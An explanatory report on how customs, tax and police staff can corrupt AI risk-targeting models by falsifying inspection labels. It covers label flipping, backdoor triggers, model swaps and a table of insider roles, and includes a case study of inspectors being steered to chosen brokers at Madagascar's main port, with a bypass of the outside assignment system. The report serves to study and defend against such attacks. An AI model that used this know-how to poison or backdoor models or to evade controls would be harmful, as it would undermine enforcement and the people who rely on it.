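# Insider manipulation of training data in AI systems that select targets for enforcement

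## How risk-targeting models choose what to inspect

Customs, tax and police agencies can examine only a small share of shipments, tax returns and people. Many now use a risk-targeting model, a computer model that scores declarations, tax returns or people to help staff choose which to examine. The model learns from records of earlier examinations, which the agency's own staff write. An employee who falsifies these records can change whom the model selects months later. Such an employee is an insider, a person who misuses authorised access. Contractors and a software vendor's staff can also be insiders.

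Customs is the clearest example of this arrangement, and it also shows why agencies have to select what to inspect. *GraphFC* (Singh, Tsai and colleagues, 2023) reports that, of 90 countries, around 40% physically inspect less than 5% of imports and up to 60% inspect less than 10%. Even reviewing X-ray images takes more time than officers have. *Smarter Screening*, a World Trade Organization case study, reports that customs analysts in Lithuania face about 1,000 images of trucks and railway wagons on a day when every border post is open. A single train can have 60 wagons, and the analysts have at most 30 minutes to check them all.

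### Scoring a declaration

A broker files a customs declaration for a container of cotton shirts. The form states what the goods are, their value, origin and tariff code, and the names of the importer and freight agent. Each of these items is a feature, a piece of information that a computer can compare across declarations.

The simplest way to use features is a hand-written rule. Laporte's *Risk management systems* (2011) described customs services in developing countries that kept blacklists of goods, origins and importers and added some shipments at random. If a country was on the list, every declaration from it went to inspection, even when the importer was well known and reliable. Officers opened many containers this way, and in Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Mali and Senegal they often recorded offences in fewer than 3% of them. Most customs administrations still relied on rules in 2023, according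 to Singh and colleagues. Staff can read a rule and see why it flagged a shipment, but an expert has to keep it up to date.

Laporte's alternative was a statistical score. For each importer, divide the number of declarations with a recorded infraction over the past year by the importer's total number of declarations. Do the same for each tariff code, each country of origin and so on, then combine the rates. One version took a weighted average of three rates, with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose officers have found infractions in 4% of the shirt importer's past declarations, 2% of those under the same tariff code and 1% of those from the same country. With the weights in that order, the score is

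(0.5 × 0.04) + (0.3 × 0.02) + (0.2 × 0.01) = 0.028.

The agency compares this number with a threshold that it sets itself, and assigns the declaration to an inspection channel: release, document check or physical inspection. It chooses the threshold mostly according to how many containers it can open. Laporte tried the weighted average on 104,697 declarations from the two main customs offices in Dakar, of which 1,105 had a recorded infraction. A threshold of 0.02 would have sent 9.2% of declarations to inspection and caught 90% of the recorded infractions. A threshold of 0.01 would have caught 96.6%, but sent 20.6% of declarations to inspection. The shirts would go to inspection under either threshold.

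A learned model does not need hand-picked weights. Staff assemble a training set of old declarations, each with its features and a label that the model learns to predict, here 1 for fraud and 0 for no fraud. A program then adjusts the model until its scores fit the labels as closely as possible. Laporte tried two textbook models of this kind, logit and probit, and both did worse than the weighted average. Inspecting 10 to 12% of declarations caught only 82 to 84% of the infractions. Laporte attributed this to the data, because only about 1% of the declarations had an infraction. Later systems often combine many decision trees, in which each branch is a small rule that the program derives from the training set. In an example from Singh and colleagues, one branch selects declarations with a gross weight above 100 kg and a quantity below five.

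To find out whether a model works, its builders need a test set, meaning labelled cases that they kept out of training. Laporte seems to have scored the same twelve months that supplied the infraction rates, which probably makes the results look better than they should. For example, an importer with one declaration and one infraction gets a rate of 1, so its score is based on the same infraction it is supposed to predict. A fairer test would compute the rates on one year and score the next.

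These methods can be combined. Laporte recommended keeping random checks alongside the score, using rules to catch new kinds of fraud that intelligence officers report, and automatically selecting any declaration with a feature that is new to the database. A container can therefore be selected for inspection in several ways, only some of which use the model.

### From the officer's check back to the model

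An officer opens the container of shirts, compares the contents with the declaration and records an inspection result, such as fraud or no fraud. That result settles the case for the importer, but the agency keeps it. When staff next retrain the model, they add the shipment's record to the training set, with the officer's result as the label.

Lithuania runs this whole loop in a system called DIRVA, which its customs service built with the software company Novian. When a truck or wagon passes through a scanner, DIRVA checks whether the image is usable, identifies the type of vehicle, reads its number and finds the matching declaration. It then searches the image for anomalies, gives a risk score as a percentage and draws a box around anything suspicious. Analysts at headquarters see the vehicles in order of risk, and an analyst always makes the final decision on whether to rescan a vehicle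 or have officers open it. After a physical inspection, staff enter the result in DIRVA. The WTO lists two later uses for it: evaluating the system's performance and training its models further.

Inspection records are used for both evaluation and training, so a false entry distorts both. If DIRVA correctly flags a wagon but an officer falsely records that it held nothing unusual, the people checking the model will count the flag as a false alarm, and the wagon will be used as a clean example in the next round of training.

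Containers that nobody opens produce no label, a problem statisticians call selective labels. Some agencies inspect a few low-risk shipments to learn about them, a practice called exploration, but labels remain scarce. Singh and colleagues took about two million labelled declarations from one country, hid varying shares of the labels and trained standard models on the rest. Performance held reasonably steady while more than 30% of the labels remained and fell sharply below that. Around 72% of the 90 countries in their figures inspect less than 30% of shipments. With so few labels, each officer's entry presumably influences the model more than it would in a field where labels are plentiful.

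### The same loop in tax and policing

In tax, the return corresponds to the declaration and the audit to the inspection. The label is the adjustment, the extra tax the auditor finds due. The US Internal Revenue Service has for decades ranked individual returns with a formula called the discriminant function, which it estimates from the results of past audits. Employees screen the high-scoring returns and choose which ones to audit.

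Police models score places for patrol or people for attention. Officers control less of the training data than customs inspectors do, because victims and witnesses supply many crime reports. But officers write up their own stops, searches and many of their arrests, so a model that learns from those records depends on their honesty much as a customs model depends on inspectors' honesty.

### What agencies use now

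In mid-2024 the World Customs Organization (WCO) surveyed its 186 members and got 116 replies. Twelve administrations had fully deployed AI or machine learning, 43 were developing or piloting it, and 45 were planning it (WCO, 2024). The number using it has probably grown much larger since. Jo (2026), who manages BACUDA, the WCO project that trains customs services in data analysis, writes in *Data Governance as the Foundation for AI in Customs* that many members have begun deploying AI in risk management, revenue collection and fraud detection, but gives no new count.

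China is among the heaviest users of these models. By late 2024 its customs administration had developed 24 and was building 20 more, according to the WCO's *Case study on the adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2026). Some target particular problems, such as illegal solid waste or unsafe food. They use CatBoost, a widely used decision-tree method. The administration's risk management department develops the models and oversees their use nationwide, while a centre in Huangpu manages the projects and evaluates performance. Tunisia's customs directorate has announced a model that, according to iAfrica, uses the type of goods, country of origin, declared value, and the trader's import history and profile. The United States is developing what the White House calls a "detective border". It will compare shipment data with routing histories, check ownership and production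 capacity, and look for mismatches between X-ray images and declared contents, according to Fortune's *Trump trade enforcers deploy AI in tariff evasion crackdown* (2026).

Risk-targeting models are mostly predictive systems with one job each. Generative AI, which writes text and code, came to this work later. *How AI Can Help Both Tax Collectors and Taxpayers* (Cantens and Tourpe, 2025) found that most tax authorities' efforts with generative AI were at an early, experimental stage in February 2025 and focused on communicating with taxpayers. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Compliance Risk Analysis* (Aslett, Cantens and colleagues, 2025), a technical note published by the International Monetary Fund that August, describes four roles for generative AI in deciding whom to examine. It can be an assistant that summarises documents, a consultant that advises on a case, a collaborator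 that does a large part of the research and analysis, or an autonomous agent that handles cases within fixed limits and with little supervision.

In one teaching experiment, a generative AI service received a spreadsheet of businesses that a tax agency had already audited, with the resulting tax adjustment in the last column, and a description of the desired analysis in ordinary English. The software labelled each business 1 if its adjustment was above the median of about 27,633 and 0 if it wasn't, then wrote and ran the code for a predictive model. The model scored 0.65 on a standard measure of ranking, which means it would place a randomly chosen high-adjustment business above a low-adjustment one 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The service reported that auditing the businesses with higher turnover would bring in more money, even with a slightly lower share of hits. The experiment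 shows how little technical skill it now takes to build a selection model, and how directly such a model depends on what past auditors recorded.

### What staff may override

Lithuania's rule that an analyst makes the final decision matches the general advice to customs services. The WCO's *Detailed Report on The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), which the organisation has not formally approved, recommends keeping a "human in the loop", meaning that officers review and validate the model's recommendations and remain legally responsible for the decision. China Customs has been developing such an approach for its TianXuan control model. Aslett and colleagues want tax and customs analysts to stay accountable for any decision that AI influences, and for how the data is collected and used in training.

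Human validation is useful because an officer may know about a war, a closed port or a change in the law that isn't reflected in the model's training data. But an officer who can override the model can also discard a correct recommendation. The WCO acknowledges this risk and advises backing human validation with an integrity policy against bias and corruption. It also suggests using officers' feedback to retrain the models. If an agency combines human validation with this retraining, a corrupt officer can release a shipment and also cause the retrained model to rate similar shipments as safer.

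### When the person who writes the label gains from a false one

Data poisoning means deliberately changing training data to change how the trained model behaves. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attacks that degrade a model's performance overall from attacks that change its answers on a few chosen cases. Overall degradation usually shows up in ordinary performance figures.

Label flipping is a form of poisoning that changes only the labels, for example from fraud to no fraud, and leaves the goods, importer and declared value as they were. NIST calls it an effective way to cause errors on chosen targets if the attacker controls the labels, since a few mislabelled examples can teach the model the wrong answer.

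A backdoor is a learned rule that makes a model produce an attacker's chosen output when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In customs, the trigger might be an odd but harmless combination of package count and port of loading. The model behaves normally on every other declaration, so routine tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

NIST adds that researchers mostly study targeted poisoning by attackers who cannot control the labels. That makes sense for a malware detector, for example, where criminals can submit files but someone else labels them. In customs, however, officers write the labels as part of their job.

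Most people who label data for machine learning have no stake in the answer, but customs officers can. Their labels determine what an importer owes and whether the goods get through, so the importer has a reason to pay for a false one. An officer may also write "no fraud" out of fear or to avoid the work of unloading a container. At a conference in March 2026, a senior WCO official cited survey data in which up to 20% of customs officials in some administrations reported threats or pressure from organised crime, according to Freight News. These officers don't need to know anything about machine learning to damage the model, because the damage is a side effect of letting one container through.

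The usual remedies for poor data don't fully address insider manipulation. Jo warns that no model can produce reliable results from records that are inaccurate, incomplete or inconsistent across systems, and lists data quality among six pillars of good governance, along with clear responsibilities, security and monitoring. Checks for gaps and contradictions will catch a careless officer's mistakes, but a bribed officer can falsify only the field that matters, and the record will still match every other document in the file because the importer's papers contain the same false information.

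A single false entry can keep a container from being inspected. Suppose the shirt importer's 4% rate came from two infractions in 50 declarations. If the officer in one of those cases had written "no fraud", the importer's rate would be 2% and the new container's score would fall from 0.028 to 0.018, which is below the 0.02 threshold for inspection.

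## Which staff can alter the data, the model or the decision

The officer in the shirt example could change one field in one record. A colleague who maintains the selection rules could exempt every shirt importer in an afternoon, and whoever installs the software could replace the whole model. These positions are easier to compare if we separate what each person can change from what that person knows.

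NIST classifies attackers of predictive models by what they can control. Some control the training data, its labels, the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or the source code. Others control only the inputs that the finished model scores, or can only send it queries and read the answers. NIST also classifies attackers by what they know, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about the system, to white-box attackers, who know all of it. The table applies these distinctions to the usual division of work in a customs service. Actual permissions vary, and in a small agency one person may hold several of these jobs.

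| Role | Can change | Usually knows | What a change achieves | Usual trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front-line inspector | Results of their own inspections, and sometimes features such as weight or quantity | The goods, the traders and local habits, but little about the model | Clears one shipment now and may lower the scores of similar ones later | A result under the officer's name, while the goods themselves leave |
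| Risk analyst | Rules, watch lists and thresholds | What the system selects and why | Exempts or targets a trader, product or route at once | A dated rule change, often with a plausible reason |
| Data engineer | Which records enter the training set, and in what form | The structure of the data and often all the labels | Alters or drops many records in one step | Code history, and mismatches between the original records and the training set |
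| Model developer | Features, training program, tests and the model itself | Nearly everything about the model, less about individual traders | Shifts scores broadly or plants a backdoor | Code history and training logs |
| System administrator | Access rights, stored files and the installed model | Where everything is, but perhaps little about customs fraud | Replaces a model or edits records afterwards | System logs, which the same person may control |
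| Manager with override power | Individual decisions, staff postings and approvals | Cases, staff and priorities | Releases or stops a shipment, or pressures a subordinate | A named override, or almost nothing if the order was oral |
| Vendor's staff | Software, updates and sometimes training | The product's internals, often better than the agency does | Can affect every agency that uses the product | Update and contract records, which the agency may be unable to check against the code |

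Inspectors meet traders and see the goods, but have no control over how the model uses their labels. Developers can alter every score, even if they have never met an importer. Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, divide a machine learning project among eight roles and treat five of them as able to poison the model: the data's owner, its provider, the person who trains the model, and the suppliers of code and ready-made models. They note that people in the two data roles cannot change the model's settings. An inspector is roughly a data provider in this scheme.

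In collusion, one attacker's work makes another's easier. According to NIST, backdoors are the only attacks in the literature that require control of both the training data and the inputs to the finished model. In customs, inspectors write the labels and importers write the declarations, so an inspector and an importer who collude control both. They would still need to know how to build a backdoor, which few inspectors or importers do.

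Administrators have a more direct route. *AI Integrity* (2026), which deals with backdoors in AI systems, raises the possibility of a model swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and replaces the legitimate one with it. An audit of inspection results would find nothing wrong, because the results would be unaltered. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that leading AI developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend against sophisticated insiders, such as those working with a foreign intelligence service. A customs administration probably has weaker security than these companies, but most of its corrupt staff will be much less sophisticated.

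Vendors matter more in a system like Lithuania's DIRVA, which a software company helped build, than in China, where customs staff develop the models.

### What an insider might want

An insider may want to shield one trader or a type of fraud, direct inspections at a rival, or degrade the whole system. Laporte's weighted score gives a rough idea of how much falsification each goal takes.

Shielding one trader requires the least data manipulation. One false entry was enough to bring the shirt importer below the 0.02 threshold for inspection, because an importer has few declarations and its own rate carries the most weight.

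An inspector would find it harder to shield a type of fraud than a single importer. Suppose officers found infractions in 20 of 1,000 shirt declarations. Recording ten of those 20 as clean would lower the infraction rate for shirts from 2% to 1%. Because the tariff code has a weight of 0.3, each shirt importer's score would fall by only 0.003, compared with the 0.01 that the single false entry took off one importer's score. Inspectors would therefore need many false records, probably from several people or ports, whereas a risk analyst could get the same protection by changing one rule.

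To direct inspections at a rival, an insider has to record false infractions. Suppose a competing shirt importer has 50 declarations, no infractions and a score of 0.008, all from the tariff code and the country. One invented infraction raises the score to 0.018, and a second to 0.028. From then on, honest officers inspect the rival's shirts. But the rival has to pay for offences it did not commit, and may well appeal. Traders have no reason to appeal against a false clean result, because they benefit from it.

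Someone with a grievance might want to degrade the system. So might officers who used to choose which containers to open and could sell that choice, because they gain if managers stop trusting the model. Errors scattered across many records would be enough to degrade it. They would show up in the performance figures, but managers might blame the software.

*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies (INSS), similarly distinguishes two kinds of insider. Aggrieved insiders typically insert conspicuous errors or do obvious damage. Co-opted insiders, recruited by a foreign state, a business rival or a criminal group, plant subtle, lasting weaknesses. The customs officer who works for a smuggler is a co-opted insider, but may not be planting weaknesses on purpose.

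### Bribery, threats, carelessness and honest mistakes

Suppose a container holds undeclared shoes and the officer records "no fraud". The training set receives the same row whether the officer took a bribe, gave in to a threat, skipped the unloading, or searched properly and missed the shoes.

Official guidance covers this mixture. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and other American, Australian, British and New Zealand agencies, notes that data from third parties may be inaccurate by accident or through malice. The Center for Development of Security Excellence's *Insider Risk Mitigation Programs*, a US guide for food and agriculture businesses, defines an insider threat as anyone with authorised access who harms the organisation "wittingly or unwittingly", and includes vendors and suppliers. Under the narrower definition, which requires misuse of access, the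 officer who honestly missed the shoes is not an insider. The threatened officer is both an insider and a victim, which makes the case awkward.

False entries affect the model through their pattern across many records. Bribes and threats concentrate false entries on particular traders, whose shipments then look safe. A careless officer probably skips the containers that take longest to unload, so the model may learn that bulky mixed loads are safe. That helps any smuggler who uses such loads, even though nobody paid a bribe. Honest mistakes should be most common where goods are hardest to find, which makes well-hidden contraband look rarer than it is. These patterns overlap, and nobody can tell an officer's motive from a single record. The agency can correct the label without knowing the motive, but it needs to know the motive to decide whether to prosecute, protect or train the officer.

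Data poisoning strictly has to be deliberate, so motive also determines whether a false record counts. An officer who takes a bribe to clear one container may give no thought to the model but still produces the kind of false label a poisoner would want. This incidental poisoning is probably much more common than the intended kind, since it needs only ordinary corruption and an agency that trains its model on its own inspection results.

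### How insiders differ from the attackers in most research

Researchers usually assume the attacker is an outsider. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* (2024) sets out the common assumptions. The victim uses its own well-tested code to train a model on a large, unvalidated dataset from an outside source. The attacker can view and modify part of that dataset but has no control over training. The attacker in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) has even less access, and knows nothing about the target malware detector or the rest of its training data. This attacker submits altered files to antivirus services through public channels, expecting that someone building a detector will collect them with the wrong labels.

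Critics have argued that research on poisoning often gives the outside attacker too much power. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier review of 16 poisoning papers, of which 13 let the attacker alter 10 to 30% of the training data and three allowed more. When Grosse and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work with AI, 71.6% answered that their training data was not accessible. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of the field, likewise describes attacks as more realistic if they need only a small fraction of the data.

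These criticisms apply less to insiders. Grosse and colleagues measured third-party access, and an agency that blocks all outsiders can still have hundreds of its own staff writing labels every day.

An insider's labels are also far from a random sample of the data. For example, an officer who writes only 2% of a customs service's labels would have written 40% of the labels for one importer if they had carried out 10 of its 25 inspections.

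The inspector also has less choice than the attacker in the experiments over which labels to corrupt. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) studies an attacker who can change only labels, which is the closest match to an inspector's power. This attacker trains models on a collection of 50,000 small photographs, uses the results to score every example, and then changes the 1,500 labels (3%) that will do the most damage. An inspector can label only the cases that come up on shift, so such experiments probably overstate what one corrupt inspector could do to a model with the same number of false labels.

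The same difference weakens one estimate in the INSS memorandum. Hershkovitz argues that employees and contractors can add a few poisoned examples or modify existing ones, and that paid labellers are hard to catch if most of their work is accurate. The memorandum suggests that 3 to 5% of labellers, if hostile and coordinated, could significantly alter a model. It cites the research that introduced the attack Dey and Islam study. In that attack, the attacker chooses the most useful 3% of labels from the entire dataset, whereas 3% of labellers could alter only the labels assigned to them.

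Hershkovitz is more convincing on access and motive than on how often insiders manipulate training data. The memorandum warns about fraud detection, visa screening and benefit payments, but none of its four main case studies involves a corrupt employee. They cover Microsoft's Tay chatbot, the editing of Wikipedia and a public image collection, a Russian-linked propaganda network, and an experiment on doses of the drug warfarin.

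Customs labels are also harder to check than labels on photographs. Anyone can see that a picture of a dog labelled "cat" is wrong, but a customs record contains the trader's own description of goods that have since left the port, and the officer's entry may be the only evidence of what was in the container. Stored X-ray images are a partial exception. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, assumes that inspection would immediately expose a flipped label, as it would with photographs. *Protecting against simultaneous data poisoning attacks* assumes that defenders have 250 examples guaranteed to be clean. A customs service would normally have to take such examples from records written by the officers it is trying to check.

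The NSA advises organisations to protect data against insider threats from the moment they take it in, but an officer who is authorised to enter data may already have falsified it by then.

An experiment with a different kind of system shows how trust can weaken a check. *MemSentry* (2026) describes a filter that accepts new entries in an AI agent's memory, sends them to a human reviewer or quarantines them. The researchers simulated a verified insider and gradually increased the insider's authorisation. When the insider had no authorisation, the filter sent every entry that needed human review to a reviewer. When the insider had full authorisation, it sent 91% of them using the best of four text classifiers and 3% using the worst. These figures do not carry over to customs, but an agency that exempts its most trusted officers from second checks is making a similar choice.

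### Whether a bribe would be cheaper

People may have little reason to corrupt a model if they can pay the officer on duty, get a tip-off about which containers officers will open, or ask a manager for an override. Grosse and colleagues point out that people attack a system only if they expect the benefit to exceed the cost. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that, for someone who already has access, ordinary cyberattacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model.

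The objection is right for a single container, because a bribe works immediately, while a false label does nothing until the agency updates the importer's history or retrains the model. Even then, the label's effect is uncertain.

The objection is weaker for a trader who ships regularly. Bribing an officer helps only with the shipments that officer handles, whereas a false record also affects shipments that reach honest officers. The shirt importer files about one declaration a week. If both of its offences were recent, the single false entry could keep it below the threshold for most of the next year, until the other offence dropped out of Laporte's twelve-month rates. One bribe would then have let dozens of containers pass without inspection.

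The protection has limits. If an honest officer finds fraud in a random check, the importer's score goes back above the threshold. In a model trained on two million examples, one false label will usually change very little unless the importer's past results are also a feature.

Another problem with the objection is that bribery often includes corrupting the model, so the two are not always alternatives. An officer who opens a container and lets the contraband through still has to record a result. The trader's payment for the container's release therefore also buys a false label.

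Other easy methods affect the data differently. If a manager overrides the model and releases a container unopened, there is no inspection result, so any fraud stays unknown and the shipment gets no label. The override enters the training data only if the agency also retrains on staff feedback and counts it as evidence that the model was wrong. A tip-off can mislead the model without a false record. A trader who knows that an inspection is coming can make sure that this shipment is honest, so the officer truthfully records "no fraud" and the trader's infraction rate falls.

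The objection applies fairly well to intended poisoning by inspectors, which is probably rare, but hardly at all to incidental poisoning. It is also weak for risk analysts, who can change a rule in minutes and protect every shipment that the rule covers. Intended manipulation becomes more attractive where repeated bribery is difficult, for example where a computer assigns inspectors at random and traders cannot know whom to pay. Even there, corrupt staff may find it easier to interfere with the assignment, as they did at Madagascar's main port, than to manipulate the model.

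## Manipulated inspections at Madagascar's main port

Toamasina handles about half of Madagascar's non-oil imports, and between 2015 and 2018 some brokers there could apparently choose who inspected their goods. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2021) uses the port's records from those years, including inspectors' changes to declarations and any change of inspector, to look for brokers whose declarations went to the same inspector unusually often.

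The port had about 16 inspectors at a time. Each oversaw roughly $17 million of tax revenue a year, or 1.3% of all the tax Madagascar collected. They dealt with about 46 brokers, many of whom had worked for customs or hired people who had. Some brokers charged importers a fixed price per container with taxes included, so they kept whatever tax they avoided.

Inspectors earned around $11,000 a year, 21 times the country's GDP per person, plus 5 to 20% of the fines they issued. In the researchers' 2017 nationwide survey, only 23% of inspectors believed that their colleagues acted with integrity, and 6% reported that the service punished unethical conduct. Nearly a third reported regular threats from businesses.

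### From registration to release

A broker first registers the declaration in ASYCUDA, customs software that the United Nations developed and more than 100 customs agencies use. GasyNet, a public-private partnership that helps Madagascar's customs service with risk analysis, gives the declaration a risk score from 1 to 9 and recommends an inspection channel. Yellow means a document check and red means a physical inspection, but the inspector can change the channel. For a few high-risk declarations, GasyNet also issues valuation advice, a detailed report on what the goods are probably worth. Undervaluation makes up about two-thirds of recorded customs fraud in Madagascar.

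Under the official rule, ASYCUDA assigns each new declaration to the logged-in inspector with the fewest declarations waiting. Fast inspectors therefore receive more declarations, but chance should determine which ones. Economists call this random assignment conditional on productivity. The port manager can move a declaration to another inspector, for example when the assigned one is ill, and did so in about 6% of cases.

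The inspector then checks the declaration, corrects the value, weight or tariff code if necessary, records whether there was fraud and works out the tax. The broker or importer pays, and the goods leave.

### The excess interaction test

If assignment is random, an inspector should handle about the same share of every broker's declarations. Chalendard and colleagues therefore calculated an excess interaction share for each pair of broker and inspector in each half-year. It is the share of the broker's declarations that the inspector handled, minus the expected share, which is the inspector's share of all declarations at the port.

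Suppose an inspector handles 6% of the port's declarations in a half-year, and one broker registers 200. About 12 of them should go to this inspector. If 34 do, the excess interaction share is

34/200 − 0.06 = 0.17 − 0.06 = 0.11.

Chance will pair some inspectors and brokers more often than expected. In this example, random assignment would give the inspector between about 5 and 19 of the broker's declarations 95% of the time, so 34 is very unlikely. For a stricter test, the researchers drew 1,000 plausible sets of productivity figures for the inspectors and simulated 10,000 random assignments with each set. They flagged a pair only if its real count was above the 99th percentile of the simulated counts for at least 99% of the sets.

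The test flags pairs of brokers and inspectors, so it cannot pick out individual declarations. All 34 declarations in the example would count as suspect, although about 12 would have gone to that inspector anyway. The test also misses any deal that a broker makes with an inspector after an honest random assignment. If every inspector took bribes on the same terms, brokers would have no reason to choose among them, and the test would find nothing.

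A more direct test would check whether each declaration went to the least busy inspector. The researchers could not run it because the customs system did not log when each inspector was connected or exactly when it assigned each declaration.

Between January 2015 and mid-November 2017, 4,661 of 45,058 declarations, or 10.3%, came from pairs that occurred significantly more often than expected. In an average half-year, there were 23 such pairs out of a possible 690, involving 10 of the 16 inspectors. A second method, which allowed for inspectors' weekly schedules, gave 10.1%. Among declarations that nobody had much reason to steer, the test flagged none of the untaxed imports and 1% of imports from trusted traders, whose goods customs does not inspect.

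Most of the steering seems to have happened inside the IT system. The figure was already 9.9% before the port manager made any reassignments. An outside auditor noticed that someone was using the IT administrator account several times a day, while most customs services need it a few times a year. The auditor also noticed long queues outside the office of the head of IT. One inspector complained, "I never get the good declarations." After seeing the researchers' first results, the port manager acknowledged that manipulation of assignments was common.

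### How inspectors treated the steered declarations

The flagged declarations were riskier and more valuable than the rest, as Chalendard and colleagues' figures show.

| | Significant excess interaction | Other declarations |
|---|---|---|
| Number of declarations | 4,661 | 40,397 |
| Average risk score (1 to 9) | 7.46 | 6.51 |
| Average tax rate | 36% | 30% |
| GasyNet issued valuation advice | 21% | 8% |
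| Potential tax above $20,000 | 50% | 26% |
| Inspector recorded fraud | 13% | 8% |

The last row shows that inspectors recorded fraud more often in the suspect group. But these declarations were riskier to begin with, so honest inspectors should have found more fraud in them. To compare similar declarations, the researchers ran a regression that held constant the risk score, tax rate, inspection channel and several other features, as well as the inspector, broker, country of origin, product type and month.

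With these controls, an increase of 0.10 in the excess interaction share was associated with a fall of 2.75 percentage points in the chance that the inspector recorded fraud, about a third of the 8% base rate. The paper's text gives this as a 2.8 percent reduction, but the unit is percentage points because the outcome is a yes-or-no variable. The same increase was associated with clearance times about a fifth shorter, or some four hours. Inspectors also raised the declared value by less, a difference of 0.8% of the value compared with an average correction of about 2%.

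To estimate the lost revenue, the researchers worked out what tax would have been due if the goods had cost what exporting countries reported and weighed what the port's scales showed. They then estimated how the gap between this amount and the tax paid grew with excess interaction. Their formula for the tax that customs would have collected without the scheme is

tax paid × exp(2.085 × excess interaction share).

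At a share of 0.11, the multiplier is about 1.26, so a declaration that brought in $10,000 would have brought in about $12,600. Revenue across the port would have been about 3% higher. *Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2023), the version published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics, gives the same 3% figure. An earlier draft, *Technology (Ab)use and Corruption in Customs* (Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues, 2020), put it at 4%.

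The estimate is rough. It falls to 0.9% if the reference prices come from Madagascar's own import records and nobody corrects the weights. The 2.085 also shrinks to 1.126 when the regression controls for the inspector, the broker and the risk score. The researchers left those controls out because corruption may affect them, but without them, some of the 3% could reflect brokers who would have undervalued their goods anyway.

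In an average half-year, the top inspector accounted for 33% of the losses and the top two for 55%. Yet inspectors with more excess interaction collected more tax per declaration than their colleagues. They collected much less than their colleagues on declarations with more than $20,000 of potential tax, but the steering brought them so many of these that their overall average was still higher. The World Bank's *Five operational lessons from new research on corruption in customs*, by three of the researchers, adds that this higher average made them harder to catch.

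### Could the pattern be innocent?

Chalendard and colleagues inferred corruption from the pattern in the records and from what auditors and staff told them. Because they did not observe any bribes, they tested several other explanations.

The effect on fraud findings stayed at 2.8 points when the researchers controlled for how many of a broker's declarations the inspector had recently cleared, which suggests that inspectors weren't just trusting brokers they knew well. Familiarity also wouldn't explain why the steered declarations were riskier. The results barely changed when the researchers controlled for workload, since busy inspectors might check less carefully, or when they dropped the few declarations that brokers registered at night or at weekends.

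The researchers tested another explanation, that IT staff took bribes to send goods to honest inspectors who were bad at valuing them. They compared how each inspector handled the same product for different brokers. Inspectors still corrected prices less for the brokers they met too often, which incompetence would not explain.

The result for clearance time held up in every version of the analysis. The result for fraud findings was less robust. Without controls for the broker, it was not statistically significant. With separate controls for each importer in each half-year, it shrank to about 1 percentage point and was only weakly significant. The estimate of 2.75 points is therefore near the top of a plausible range, although nearly all the evidence points in the same direction.

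### Assignment by an outside firm

After seeing an early version of the study, the director general of customs ordered internal audits. The customs service suspended the head of IT, and it punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire early. On 18 November 2017 it handed the job of assigning inspectors to GasyNet, which used its own software.

Excess interaction, which had been rising until then, dropped almost to zero, and tax revenue rose for the first few months. The drop confirms that the old system had not been assigning inspectors at random, but it doesn't establish why, since properly random software would also have removed an accidental fault.

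About four months later, excess interaction came back. IT staff had found that they could temporarily switch off the automatic message that notified GasyNet of a new declaration. While it was off, GasyNet could not assign an inspector, and the old arrangements could continue. GasyNet never received 1,275 of the year's 17,736 declarations (7.2%).

Some of these probably belonged to honest brokers who happened to register goods while the message was off. But 36% were in significant excess interaction, and the withheld declarations tended to go to inspectors whom the same brokers had met too often before the reform. Declarations that GasyNet did assign showed hardly any excess interaction, and the little they showed had no connection with fraud findings. Among the withheld ones, a 0.10 increase in the excess interaction share was associated with roughly 4 percentage points fewer fraud findings.

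The withheld declarations had an average risk score of 7.3, against 6.1 for the others. Even so, the risk system sent only 4% of them to physical inspection, compared with 17% of the others. The researchers do not explain this. Accomplices may also have interfered with the assignment of inspection channels, or the brokers may have known how to avoid physical inspection.

The researchers estimate that this second scheme cost 2.6% of the port's revenue, close to the cost of the first. This estimate also depends on the reference prices, and it falls to 0.3% when GasyNet's valuation advice is used instead.

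The bypass was easy to detect by comparing GasyNet's list of the declarations it had assigned with the customs list of those cleared. Any declaration that appeared only on the customs list had been withheld. Even so, the bypass seems to have run for about eight months before it came to light in late November 2018. Better IT infrastructure eventually ended it.

### Performance contracts and risk comments

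Customs had already tried to change inspectors' incentives. The World Bank's *Customs Reforms in Madagascar* describes performance contracts that 15 inspectors at Toamasina signed in September 2016. Their seven indicators covered clearance speed, fraud and revenue. The best performer each quarter received $1,000, and good performers could expect training and faster promotion. Poor performers risked a transfer to a post with fewer opportunities for bribes. This was probably the stronger incentive, since many inspectors could earn more from bribes than from any bonus.

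The service transferred six of the 15. Inspectors stopped fewer shipments just to extract a bribe, and national customs revenue doubled in local currency between 2014 and 2018. As a share of GDP, revenue rose less, from 4.9% in 2014 to 5.7% in 2017. Several reforms ran at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the contracts contributed.

The contracts did not stop the steering, which became more common during their first year. Some inspectors also gamed the indicators, which customs then had to adjust. Steering could have improved an inspector's results, because steered declarations brought in more tax and, since their underlying risk was higher, more recorded fraud. After the election of a new president, customs replaced its director general and weakened the contracts, but key staff in the IT department kept their jobs.

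*Does Better Information Curb Customs Fraud?* (Chalendard, Duhaut and colleagues, 2020) describes a later trial that tested whether inspectors would record more fraud if they had better information. From October 2018 to February 2019, the researchers worked with the customs risk unit to choose high-risk declarations at random across the country. For some, the unit wrote detailed comments for the inspector, for example about prices in earlier transactions. It marked others to show that managers would review the inspector's work afterwards.

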